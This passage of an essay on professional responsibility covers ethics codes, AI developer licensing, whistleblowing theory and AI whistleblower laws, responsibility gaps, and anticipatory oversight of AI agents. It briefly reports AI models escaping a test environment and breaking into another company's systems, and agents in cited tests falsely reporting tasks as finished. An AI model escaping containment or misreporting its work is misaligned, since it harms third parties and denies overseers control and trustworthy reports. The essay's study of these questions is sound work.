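The experiment has further limits as a test of what codes contribute to preventing harm. Both groups had just read that their company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that message. The vignettes also identified the problem for participants, so the experiment didn't test whether a code helps people notice problems, which is often where prevention first fails. Nobody in the study had colleagues who had agreed to the same code, so it provides little evidence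 about Davis's claim that professionals resist pressure better when they can count on each other.

Researchers could test Davis's claim more fairly by studying teams under pressure to finish a product with a hidden danger. They could give some teams a code that every member had accepted, and then compare how often teams with and without the code found the danger and how often anyone refused to continue.

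Other research is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies of simulated decisions in other fields that found fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and others that found no significant effect. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, combined more than thirty years of research on unethical decisions at work. After accounting for other influences, it found that merely having a code made no detectable difference, while enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices. Companies that enforce their codes may also be better run in other ways, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference. Still, the finding gives reason to doubt that computing codes have much effect when most developers can ignore their penalties.

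The Volkswagen vignette also produced a more hopeful result. None of the 19 students who mentioned the real scandal afterwards would have built the software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention it. The researchers did not control which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may be more conscientious anyway. But the result suggests that codes might work better if people learned them together with the disasters that inspired the rules, and researchers could test this cheaply.

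Some companies may not have tried to put ethics into practice at all. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five firms that were developing AI. All six thought ethics was useful but said their development practices did not take it into account. They did worry about related issues, such as whether they could explain how their systems worked. The sample is tiny, and practices may have changed a lot since then.

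Vakkuri and colleagues also write that the 2018 experiment found no effect of the ACM code on practitioners' work. That overstates the result, since the experiment did not observe anyone at work.

One of the six developers made software for healthcare and said that the field's strict regulations took care of most ethical questions. The interviewers concluded that regulation raises developers' awareness. But the same developer said his team thought about ethics even less because of the regulations, which sounds more like the complacency Ladd described.

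### Is developing AI a profession?

Whitbeck thinks that professions differ from other occupations because their members master a specialised body of knowledge and use it to secure or preserve other people's well-being. AI developers have specialised knowledge, but whether they use it for anyone's well-being depends on the product, and many would describe their aim as advancing a science or building a business.

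These boundaries can move. According to Whitbeck, the American Physical Society had no code of ethics until 1992, apparently because physicists thought they belonged to a discipline rather than a profession. People gradually came to see that research affects the welfare of many others. AI developers' view of their work could change in the same way.

For now, AI development lacks most of what makes a professional code effective. Developers need no licence and have no disciplinary body of their own. They also have no common training, since some hold doctorates in machine learning while others studied physics or taught themselves to program. Existing professional societies can discipline members who develop AI. For example, anyone can complain about a member of the Australian Computer Society under its *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints*. But developers can avoid this oversight by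 not joining.

This is also a problem for Davis's argument from fairness. An engineer who presents herself as a professional engineer benefits from the reputation of engineers who keep to the code. An AI developer who has never claimed to belong to a profession can say she agreed to nothing. The reasons from risk, power and vulnerability still give her a duty of care, but that duty doesn't come from an agreement with her colleagues.

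Brent Mittelstadt made an early version of this case in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Many organisations had published principles for AI that resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that such principles work in medicine because doctors have things that AI developers lack:

- Doctors share the aim of promoting patients' health and have a duty to put patients' interests first, while developers also have to serve their company's interests.
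- Medicine has a long history of working out what good practice means.
- Doctors have tested ways to turn principles into decisions about particular patients.
- Courts and professional bodies can hold doctors to account.

The comparison makes accountability in medicine look stronger than it is. The New York study of malpractice claims found that very few patients injured by negligence ever make a claim. But the comparison does explain why copying medicine's principles without its institutions achieves little. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI, and thought it odd that societies license doctors and lawyers but not the people who build systems to replace their judgement.

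The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma develops the idea much further in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, work together on technical standards for particular fields, and police themselves. She wants to shift control over design from companies to engineers, so that safety is built into products before they are sold. In effect, this would give AI developers the kind of protection Davis describes. An engineer who refused to approve a dangerous system could tell her employer that she would lose her licence if she approved it, and that any licensed replacement would face the same risk.

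Software engineering is a discouraging precedent for licensing. Around 2000 the ACM opposed licensing software engineers because it thought the field did not yet know enough for a licence to guarantee safe software. The council that sets American engineering examinations introduced one in software engineering in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most engineers had no reason to get the licence because few employers required it.

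The ACM's old objection to licensing may apply even more to AI. An examination can test whether someone knows how to keep a bridge standing, but researchers still disagree about how to make an advanced AI system safe. A licence based on immature knowledge could give the public false confidence. It could also exclude self-taught people, or protect established companies from competition, as the ban on price bidding protected engineers. Developers could move to a country that requires no licence.

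These objections are strongest against licensing everyone who writes AI software. It would be easier to defend requiring a named and qualified person to sign before a company releases one of its most capable systems. She would certify that people had run the tests a competent developer would run, and that someone had looked at the combined risk as well as the separate parts, but she would not have to guarantee that the system was safe. To sign honestly, she would need access to every team's results and the power to delay the release. Because few companies build such systems, few people could replace her, and an agreement to refuse works best when there are few replacements.

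## What should employees do when a warning is ignored?

A company can make one person responsible for signing off on a product's safety and then pressure that person to approve it. Suppose the insulin pump company has appointed a safety manager. She adds up the teams' figures, finds a risk of 4.9%, which is above the company's limit of 3%, and reports it. Her director tells her to approve the pump anyway.

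She can take the matter to the director's superiors or the board. This usually harms her least and can work fastest, because they can change the design themselves. Most whistleblowers report internally first, as the Council of Europe (2012) noted, and early reports let employers act before serious damage occurs. But she may wait months for an answer while the pump goes on sale.

She can also refuse to sign, though she may lose her job. If the company cannot release the pump without her signature, refusing stops the release until someone overrules or replaces her. If the company can release it anyway, she avoids taking part in the wrong but protects nobody.

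An employee who resigns ends her part in the work and may attract attention if she explains why she left. She also loses her salary, her access to the test results and any influence over the design. If she leaves without explaining why, she does almost nothing for patients, and the company may replace her with someone more willing to sign off.

An employee whose warning is ignored can take it to a regulator, which can demand documents, run tests and order a recall. She can give the regulator confidential material without making it public. However, the regulator may be slow or have no authority over a new kind of product, and her employer may guess that she was the source.

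Going public warns patients directly and puts pressure on a regulator that has done nothing. It is also the most dangerous option for her career and the hardest to take back if she is wrong. It can also fail. Workers and a journalist raised concerns about the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal before gas escaped from it in 1984 and killed thousands of people, but according to *Leaks, Legislation and Freedom of Speech* the local authority ignored their warnings.

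Whistleblowing usually means going to a regulator or the public. It makes sense to leave this until last when there is time, but an employee who learns of a danger the night before a launch may have to skip some of the earlier steps.

### De George's conditions

The American business ethicist Richard De George worked out the best-known conditions for whistleblowing in the early 1980s, partly by studying the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He lists five:

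1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and made her moral concern clear.
3. If her superior does nothing effective, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, going to the board if necessary.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
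5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

De George permits whistleblowing when the first three of his five conditions hold and requires it only when all five do. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* presents all five as conditions for permission, which would forbid many warnings that De George allows. The caution behind the list is reasonable because, as TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* points out, an unjustified disclosure can harm the organisation, and whistleblowers often make huge personal sacrifices.

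The demand for documented evidence is hardest to meet when a warning would be most useful. The danger is easy to document after fifty patients have been injured, but before the launch an engineer may have only a few timings suggesting that a slow sensor and fast software will interact badly. De George would let her speak if she had tried the internal channels, but he would not require it, so the duty becomes stronger as the chance to prevent the harm disappears. Even his permission is uncertain, because it requires that the product *will* do serious harm, and nobody can establish that when the harm is only possible. Van de Poel and Royakkers go further and say engineers should tell managers, politicians and the public about uncertainty and possible ignorance as well as known risks.

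A better rule would require less evidence when the person receiving the warning can check it. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the pump has a flaw that would injure 50 patients. If she says nothing, 10 patients will be injured on average. If she tells a regulator, who tests the pump and finds any flaw before the launch, the delay harms one patient who needed the pump sooner. If she goes to the newspapers, the flaw injures nobody, but frightened patients also stop using safe pumps, and 15 of them are harmed.

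On these figures, she should tell the regulator, but she has too little evidence to justify a public announcement. If the regulator refuses to investigate, going public becomes better than silence once the probability of a flaw exceeds 30% (15 divided by 50). She would rarely have such exact numbers, but uncertain evidence is a poor reason to keep a possible danger from someone who could investigate it quietly.

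De George's last condition has a different weakness. A company can free its employees from the duty to expose it by punishing whistleblowers so severely that the risk is no longer worth taking. That may be fair to the employees, who do not have to be heroes. But unless the law makes speaking up safer, the duty is weakest in the companies where patients most need someone to do it.

### Davis on complicity

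De George's view resembles what Ethics Sage calls the "standard theory", under which people must prevent serious harm to others if they can do so with little sacrifice. Michael Davis thinks this theory fits real whistleblowers badly. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he points out that they usually sacrifice a great deal and seldom prevent the harm, and that many speak up only after it has happened.

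Davis grounds the duty in complicity instead. On his account, an employee must reveal what she knows when:

- she learned it through her work for an organisation that she belongs to voluntarily;
- she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong;
- she believes that her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks;
- both beliefs are justified and true.

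This reasoning suits prevention because a company can wrong its patients before it injures any of them, by exposing them to a danger it has refused to examine. Evidence of neglect often exists long before evidence of harm. The safety manager cannot prove that the pump will hurt someone, but she can easily prove that her director told her to approve it at 4.9%. She also does not need to show that her disclosure will succeed, because she owes it partly to stop taking part in the wrong.

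Davis's account gives no duty to an employee who has contributed nothing. A payroll clerk's work has no real connection with the pump's design, but if she finds the director's instruction on a shared printer, she may be the only person willing to tell anyone. Goodin's argument from vulnerability applies to her, as it did to the hydrologist who found the spray in the wells. Complicity explains why the safety manager owes patients more than the clerk does, but it seems wrong to conclude that the clerk owes them nothing.

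### Citizens inside the organisation

Bovens argues that employees should keep their rights as citizens at work, because large organisations have so much power over people's lives. Citizens may criticise their government and, in serious cases, refuse to obey it, and employees need comparable freedoms if anyone is to expect them to put the public first. Bovens therefore wants legal protection for employees who responsibly refuse an order or disclose misconduct, and safe places inside the organisation to take a complaint. Without such protections, his model of individual accountability would be unfair to employees who stay silent.

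An employee also owes loyalty to her colleagues, who have shared information with her in confidence and may lose their jobs if customers leave. That loyalty gives her good reason to warn them first and to describe the problem fairly, but it does little to justify permanent silence, which would leave strangers bearing a serious risk for the sake of friendships they have no part in.

Confidentiality can protect the public too. If an engineer publishes the details of a security flaw, criminals can exploit the flaw before the company repairs it. She can usually avoid this by giving the details to a regulator and, if necessary, telling the public only that a serious flaw exists.

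The strongest objection to giving employees more freedom is that they may raise mistaken alarms, and a false accusation can ruin an honest manager. But protecting an employee from dismissal does not oblige anyone to believe her. Her employer can still investigate and conclude that she is mistaken, and the law can withhold protection from people who knowingly lie.

### How often do employers retaliate, and does anything change?

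The charity Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich analysed 1,000 cases from the charity's British advice line in *Whistleblowing: The Inside Story* (2013). Fifteen per cent of the whistleblowers said their employers had dismissed them, 60% had received no response from management, and 74% said nobody had done anything about the wrongdoing. These figures probably make whistleblowing look worse than it is, because people whose managers listen have little reason to call an advice line.

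A broader survey avoids some of this bias. In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from unfair treatment, surveyed more than 40,000 of them. About a third of those their employers had identified as the source of a report said they had faced threats or reprisals. Respondents may have misjudged their employers' motives, and federal employees have older and stronger protections than most private-sector employees.

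The risk looks much higher when the accusation is serious and public. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having to accept very different duties. The sample consists of cases that became major scandals, so the 82% figure is weak evidence of the risk to an engineer who questions a test result in a meeting.

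It is harder to find out whether disclosures lead to corrections. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined more than a million reports made by employees through American companies' internal systems. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. Perhaps managers corrected the reported problems, but well-run companies may also encourage reports and break fewer laws anyway.

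These studies mostly concern fraud and other misconduct that has already begun. None of them shows how often warnings prevent accidents, which would be very difficult to measure. But they support trying internal channels first where management responds, and they make it hard to blame an ordinary employee for being afraid to go further.

### Warnings at AI companies

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

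One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It also describes how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but her former colleagues may become more cautious either way.

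According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times reported that month that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Two months earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An employee who foresaw such an escape would have struggled to meet De George's evidence condition, because nobody could yet point to a victim.

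The law now protects some of these warnings:

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest safety risks | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Actual or likely breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
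| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people in the company | The employer, the authorities and sometimes the public | Congress, federal authorities or the employer |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending in the Senate |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give these safety employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report. But the danger must be catastrophic, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who expected the break-in at Hugging Face might have struggled to argue that it would be that bad. A researcher who trains models and has no safety duties would probably get no protection from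 these clauses, even if he saw the danger first. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe warned against giving whistleblowers a "shield of cardboard", and an employee who overestimated what SB 53 covers would be relying on protection he didn't have.

The EU rules are better suited to prevention in one respect, because they cover reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to occur. They also protect someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public interest is in imminent danger. But she must connect the danger to a breach of EU law, which may be impossible if legislators did not foresee that danger.

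Three Republican and three Democratic senators sponsored the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* when it was introduced in the US Senate in May 2025. The bill is closest to what the 2024 signatories wanted, because it would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues note that American courts have not taken these words to require a catastrophe. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double the pay she had lost, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill's sponsors also hoped to counter severance and non-disclosure agreements, which discourage employees from talking to the government, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

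The bill has made little progress. In June 2026 two of the sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September its main sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

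### Leaving in public

Some employees have resigned and explained why. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in early September 2026 and wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he also wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, had resigned that February with a letter saying the world was in peril from several crises, including AI.

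Coxon's resignation received a great deal of attention. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and lawmakers came under pressure to respond. Other events contributed to this response. The break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed people, and Anthropic disclosed another incident the day after Coxon resigned. His statement could persuade people to take the danger seriously, but it was a judgement about the whole industry and gave regulators no specific test to repeat or defect to fix.

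### A thousand signatures

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had more than 1,200 signatories. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that research.

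*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) describes the signatories' statement as a call to slow AI development, but they asked only for the means to slow it. People with quite different views could sign because the request was modest. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, published by The Decoder, reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis.

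OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply to Gold's questions. These answers were easy to give because the signatories had not asked their employers for anything.

Signing a joint statement has advantages over speaking alone. A company can dismiss one critic as disgruntled, but it cannot easily dismiss or replace a thousand employees. The signers do not have to reveal any secrets. A joint statement also suits a problem that no single company can solve, and it fits Young's model of shared responsibility.

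Large numbers of employees have less influence when they want something their company does not. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive in spring 2026 to refuse classified military work. Google made an agreement to do such work anyway. Employees with rare skills could put more pressure on a company by jointly refusing a task, though each of them would then risk their job.

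People who run the companies, such as Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed *Pacing the Frontier*. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Signatories with the authority to begin that work can do much more than sign, so signing meets very little of their responsibility.

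Collective voice therefore seems better than individual disclosure for changing the pace of an industry, but worse for stopping a particular danger. If a tester knows that a model can get out of its test environment through a particular connection, she has to report it to someone who can close that connection. A general statement would not identify it, however many people signed. Her colleagues can still help by checking her evidence and signing her report, which makes a mistake less likely and makes it harder for the company to punish her alone.

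## What does this responsibility ask of developers of advanced AI?

Preventing harm is often harder for developers of advanced AI because nobody can list in advance everything their systems might do. The programmer of an ordinary payroll program writes each rule it follows, but a learning system gets much of its behaviour from data, and even its developers may be unable to explain why it produced a particular result.

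In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning systems threaten moral responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, set out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could predict and control what caused it.
2. Nobody can adequately predict or control what a learning system does.
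3. Therefore, nobody is to blame for the harm a learning system causes.
4. Therefore, society must either give up learning systems or accept harms for which nobody is to blame.

Matthias called this a responsibility gap. The term now covers any situation where some form of responsibility seems called for but nobody can properly bear it, or nobody does.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, the one they call the culpability gap. In their example, one company builds a car with an automated driving system, a second supplies the software, a third supplies the machine learning, and other people's driving provides the data. If the car crashes, each may truthfully say they could not have predicted it. This is partly the old problem of many hands, but a system that nobody fully understands makes it worse. People who can always escape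 blame also have less reason to be careful.

The other gaps concern explanation and prevention. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to tell her patient why she reached a diagnosis, which is a gap in moral accountability. A gap in public accountability arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. For example, some American states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain the software's mistakes.

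The active responsibility gap is the risk that people who design or use AI are not aware, able or motivated enough to meet their duty to prevent harm. Somebody already has the duty in this case but is unlikely to fulfil it, whereas in the other three gaps people are looking for someone who can be blamed or can explain what happened.

Lack of awareness can be sincere. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at a technology company who believes that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that protecting people's privacy or political freedom from those products is not her job. Unlike the developers of Google Earth, she has thought about privacy and decided that it is someone else's responsibility.

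Their example of the other two causes is a group of soldiers with a new AI weapon. The soldiers know they must obey international law, but nobody has trained them well enough to use the weapon lawfully. They may also give in to superiors who want them to use it in a particular way.

Each cause needs a different remedy. An ethics course might help the manager, but it would not help a researcher who already worries about her model and cannot get computing time to test it. Giving her computing time would not help if she would lose her bonus for finding a problem that delayed the release.

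Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting a single technical or legal tool to close all four responsibility gaps. Software that explains a model's outputs will not change the mind of a manager who thinks safety is someone else's job. Stricter liability might motivate her, but it would not give her staff the skills they lack. They suggest instead designing people's roles and the technology together, so that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and people can control it. This approach is sensible, but it leaves most of the practical work to be done.

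### Does unpredictability excuse a developer?

Matthias's argument concerns blame after a harm. It is a much weaker excuse for failing to take precautions beforehand, because a developer who knows that a system is unpredictable already has a reason to take them. Similarly, someone who knows that a dog sometimes bites has a good reason to keep it on a lead, even without knowing when it will bite.

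Suppose a company tests a model in 3,000 conversations and sees no dangerous answers. A model that gave a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 1,000 would still pass this test about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If the company then released that model and people held 10 million conversations a day with it, it would give about 10,000 dangerous answers daily. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a full release would be safe.

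The company could first limit the model to 10,000 conversations with a small group of users. At the same rate, they would receive about ten dangerous answers. If the company's monitoring had a 50% chance of catching each one, the chance of missing them all would be less than 1%. The company would probably find the problem after about ten dangerous answers instead of many thousands. This assumes that the first users resemble later ones, which is doubtful if criminals wait for the full release. It also assumes that ten dangerous answers are tolerable. If a single one could help someone start an epidemic, the company should hold the model back.

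Not knowing what a system will do can give its developers duties to test it, limit what it can do, monitor it, and hold it back when those measures are not enough.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, warns against assuming that developers can accurately predict a system's benefits but cannot predict its harms. The warning is useful, though the two kinds of prediction do differ. A company may have good evidence that a model answers most medical questions well and still not know which rare question will produce a dangerous answer. But it cannot reasonably promise that the model is safe for everyone and later say that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

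A developer can plead more than ignorance, because knowing that something may go wrong is different from knowing what, and an unspecified danger is hard to guard against. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system reliably safe, van de Poel and Sand's conditions imply that she cannot be obliged to give the public a reliably safe one. And if a general awareness of danger were enough for blame, inventors would be to blame for nearly every accident with a new machine.

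According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the philosophers Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse although nobody is to blame, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think society can accept AI on similar terms, provided that developers make the risk as low as technically feasible, both in total and for each person affected.

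Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they reply that engineers know what reasonable care involves for a bridge, while people still disagree about whether anyone can set such a standard for AI. This seems right, and the developer's defence has a further problem. She does know one way to keep a model from harming the public, which is not to release it. Even this works only if her laboratory can contain the model, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a test environment can fail.

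Holding a model back deprives people of its benefits, so it is not always the right choice. But a developer can honestly argue that the risk of releasing it is worth taking only if she has tried to find out how large that risk is. Unpredictability can excuse her from blame for a harm that no competent test would have revealed, but it does not excuse her from testing.

A developer who has test results also has to use them. *Operational Agency* (2026), a proposal for tracing legal fault in AI systems, argues that the availability of safety logs and risk assessments creates a duty to act on them. It compares them to the radio receivers that let tugboat operators hear weather warnings. The operators' duty arose because radios were available, regardless of industry custom. By the same reasoning, a developer could not escape the duty by choosing to keep no records, which is a reply to critics who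 might object that the duty gives companies a reason not to keep logs.

### Answering for a harm without being to blame

Suppose a developer has tested, limited and monitored her system, and it still injures someone. On Matthias's view, nobody is responsible. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that many people are. He calls their responsibility strict moral answerability. A person is strictly answerable for a harm if:

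- she caused it, or contributed to causing it;
- she had an obligation beforehand to guard against harm of that kind.

A developer can have this responsibility without having done anything wrong. Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver fulfilled the obligation that everyone who drives has to guard against collisions, yet he still owes the parents an answer. He should explain what happened and what care he took, and acknowledge his part in it. It would be callous of him to tell them that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

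Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who thought that reasons do not disappear when people fail to act on them. A father who had good reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, has a reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver had every reason to avoid hitting the child. He can no longer do that, so he must do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as conclusive proof.

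Strict answerability differs from strict liability, under which the law can punish someone or make her pay however careful she was. The driver only has to give an answer, which may be short, and he can avoid blame by showing that he was careful. Likewise, a developer who cannot explain why a neural network produced a particular output can still explain why she thought the network was ready for release.

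The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees about the driver because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and a careful driver has no judgement to regret or change. He also argues that being answerable requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what one did, and the driver had no such opportunity when the child ran out. Kiener replies that the driver had one earlier, when he could check his brakes and decide how fast to drive. Those precautions were already a response to the reasons against hitting anyone.

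Kiener's reply is convincing, since few people would accept silence from the driver, but the responsibility it establishes demands rather little. "I did my best" may be an adequate answer from a lorry driver, but it means less from a company, whose lawyers could send the same sentence to a thousand victims. The company's answer is better if it can show what it tested, what it found and who decided to go ahead. A developer who expects to give such an answer has a reason to record these things from the start.

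Kiener thinks there is an abundance of responsibility for AI rather than a gap. He describes an engineer, Carol, whose driving software speeds up when the road looks clear and sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too.

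In another version, a fault in Dan's settings causes the crash, but Carol's backup system would have caused it if his settings had not. Kiener holds that only Dan is answerable, since Carol's system never acted. Answerability therefore differs from forward-looking responsibility. Carol may owe the victims no answer for this crash, but once she learns that her backup system could cause another, she has to repair it.

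### Setting the limits first

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking many actions, often with little supervision. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of a professor whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would gain nothing from the agent if she approved every reply herself, but if she only looks at general patterns afterwards, she may discover too late that most of the meetings it declined were with students. Each refusal looked reasonable, because students tend to ask at short notice, but together the refusals cut students off from her supervision.

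She therefore needs to set limits before the agent starts. Baum and colleagues call these limits a normative agenda. It states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then checks what it did and revises the agenda. Their argument that she owes this to others runs roughly as follows:

1. People whose roles can expose others to harm have a prior duty to guard against that harm.
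2. The limits the professor sets for her agent express the duties of her roles, such as supervising students and keeping colleagues' unpublished work confidential.
3. When she delegates work to an agent, guarding against harm consists in setting these limits, checking how the agent behaves and revising them.
4. Therefore, by doing this properly she fulfils her prior duty.

Baum and colleagues think it is a mistake to design an agent's controls before asking who will be responsible, because setting the controls is already part of the responsibility. This is a stronger claim than that oversight is useful.

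The third premise seems too strong at first, because the professor might also have to warn her students that an agent reads their messages, or decide not to use one at all. Baum and colleagues address the second possibility by counting the decision whether to deploy the agent among her obligations. This makes the premise easier to accept but less informative, since "setting limits" now covers much of what a careful person would do.

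Baum and colleagues' most demanding conclusion is that a high-risk agent must not be deployed until someone can oversee it properly. The professor must be able to express her limits as reasons with exceptions, compare the agent's behaviour with them, and change them quickly and reliably. Some agents now in use may not meet this condition, because in tests the paper cites, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. Baum and colleagues leave open whether deploying such an agent would also break European law.

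When an agent harms someone despite the professor's reasonable limits and careful checks, she has to answer for the harm but is not to blame. She can be to blame if she set the limits carelessly or never checked. If the agent ignored good limits because of how its developer built it, the developer has to answer for the harm. So a developer owes its customers an agent they can oversee, and telling them to be careful does not fulfil this duty.

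Moral luck is a problem for any such account. Two professors might set equally sensible limits, but only one professor's agent might meet a case that neither professor had thought of. It seems unfair to judge that professor more harshly. Baum and colleagues accept that luck remains, but say that it now affects whether her limits covered the case. On their account, she is answerable for the harm whether or not she could have foreseen it, but she can escape blame by showing that her failure to anticipate it was reasonable. This is a good reply in principle, but in practice the people who judge her will know what happened, and a gap in her limits will look much more obvious to them than it did to her.

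Written limits and regular reviews could also create an illusion of control. A company might produce hundreds of pages about its agents without changing what they do. Baum and colleagues admit that their framework cannot prevent this, though they think it makes the pretence easier to detect. Because they require an agent's behaviour to vary with the limits, an inspector can test whether the document controls the agent by changing a limit in a trial and seeing whether the agent behaves differently.

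Baum and colleagues' account applies to one person who supervises one or more agents. They say it needs further work before it can cover institutions that supervise agents, several people who share supervision, or agents that negotiate with one another. Large AI companies often have all three, so they can learn from the account what they must be able to do, but not yet how to divide the work.

### Is there really a gap?

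Other philosophers think the concept of a responsibility gap is confused. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, calls it defective and proposes replacing it with two concepts, the difficulty of finding out who is to blame and a misalignment of control, in which control is not distributed as it should be. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) had earlier called the concept incoherent in *Artificial agents*. They thought it diverted attention from cases where the control an agent actually exercises differs from the control it should have. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility and not in any advanced technology.

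These doubts do the most damage to Matthias's version of the gap. If somebody is to blame but the victims cannot find out who, they need an investigation rather than a new theory of blame. The idea of misaligned control is also useful for prevention. At an AI company, a tester may understand a danger but have no power over the release, while the executive who decides may never read her results. Changing who controls the release would do more to prevent harm than settling who would be to blame.

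The active responsibility gap largely withstands these criticisms, because it does not depend on anyone being free of responsibility. It arises when people who have a duty fail to notice it, are unable to fulfil it or do not care enough about it. "Gap" may be a misleading name, but the problem is familiar and researchers can look for it in a company.

### Who do experts think should act?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with the risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

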